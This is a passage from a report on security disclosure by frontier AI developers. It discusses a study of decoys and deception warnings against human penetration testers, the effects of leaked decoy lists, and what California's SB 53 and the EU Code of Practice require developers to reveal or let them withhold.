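| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 |

The testers who faced decoys and were warned that deception was possible made the least progress. They aimed one common attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys each, compared with 1.7 for those who faced decoys without a warning. They also touched their first decoy sooner, after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the vague warning led them to look for the deception. In a pilot study, a more specific warning about decoys had slowed people down at the start.

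Every tester on a network with decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting that they had broken into a real machine. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys. Warning testers without using decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some of these testers blamed their failures on deception that did not exist.

These results go against an earlier survey of the field, which concluded that deception works much better when attackers are unaware of it. The results are open to dispute. Eleven warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as further evidence of slower progress, but it could also mean that the warning made people more careful. They made many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones for lack of space, so chance may account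 for some of the differences. The testers also had only a day, though over half said their usual jobs lasted a week or more, and they faced no punishment if caught.

The organisers never told anyone which machines were decoys. A leak that reveals only that a developer uses decoys may therefore do it little harm, and might even make intruders waste more time. A leak of the decoys' addresses is more harmful, because an intruder can then avoid them. The fake tool descriptions in Claude Code were closer to the second case, because readers of the code could see how the program produced them. A developer whose list of decoys has leaked can move them and add new ones within days. The intruder then has an outdated list and good reason to distrust every machine, which may leave the developer better off than before the leak.

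### What developers publish and what the rules let them withhold

Developers already publish some general principles about their security, but very little else. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) is part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It noted that OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities gives only illustrative examples of security controls. The framework describes these controls in less detail than RAND's security levels do.

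Two sets of rules now govern how much the largest developers must reveal. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the code is voluntary, and the Commission says that the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

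| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | How the developer approaches securing unreleased weights against theft or alteration | A summary with high-level descriptions of security measures, where assessing or reducing the risks requires it |
| What the government receives | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | A description of all security measures, the attackers they should stop, and available outside security reviews |
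| What the developer may withhold from the public | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Whatever would weaken its protections or reveal sensitive commercial information |

Neither requires a developer to publish its network layout, detection rules or decoys. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the state's bill a "very light-touch approach". A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This makes it harder to use security as an excuse for hiding an embarrassing weakness, though readers still have to take the stated reason largely on trust.

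Under the European arrangement, companies reveal less to the public and much more to officials. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their report, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise, and can send it through a secure channel. They usually update it every six months for their most capable models. The Code does not specify how detailed the description of each security measure must be, but if companies describe their measures fully, the AI Office will be a worthwhile target for attackers.

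The rules will add only a little to public knowledge of thefts. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, and the theft of a security design doesn't count. The law also exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, though the state will publish anonymised summaries. The European Code calls for developers to send a first report to the authorities within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious security breach. Outsiders trying to estimate k will still depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose.

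### How much to disclose

Fuller disclosure would help the public check developers' promises. If a developer says only that its security is strong, customers and legislators can't tell whether it is. According to SB 53's findings, some developers' voluntary reports are neither consistent nor sufficient, and greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Developers face the same attackers, so they could also learn from each other's accounts of what failed, and a company that has to publish its security goal may be ashamed to set a low one.

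The argument for withholding security details is that a developer can't take them back once they are published, and that facts which seem harmless one at a time can together help an intruder through every stage of an attack. The public gets little in return, because few readers could tell from a network diagram whether the network is safe, and those few would still need to check that the real machines match the diagram.

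Most of the public benefit of disclosure comes from the parts that help attackers least. A developer can say which attackers its defences are meant to stop, who has tested those defences and when, and what the general result was. This still carries some risk, because a company that publicly admits it cannot withstand a state may attract an operation that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But strong intelligence services probably assume this already, while legislators and customers may not, so the admission is more useful to the people deciding what the company should be allowed to build.

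Inspectors can check the rest without publishing it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched several schemes for AI. The strictest, meant to withstand attacks by states, would combine audits, on-site inspections, government penetration tests and whistleblower protection. A looser scheme would have an industry body certify companies and list them in a public register. The researchers expect the strictest scheme to provide the most security and to burden companies the most.

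Legislators can also require good security without requiring anyone to describe it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, preferred New York's RAISE Act partly because the bill the state legislature had passed would require companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. This duty gives attackers no new information, but a regulator needs access to the real defences to judge whether they are reasonable.

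Inspectors, like regulators, are a possible target for spies. They can reduce the danger by examining documents on the developer's premises and keeping only their conclusions, similar to the clean rooms in the Russian source-code reviews. Mitch and colleagues list public disclosure of non-compliance as a possible sanction, but a notice that a named developer has failed its security inspection would help attackers of every skill level until the developer fixed the fault. A regulator could publish the failure after the repair, but customers would be uninformed in the meantime.
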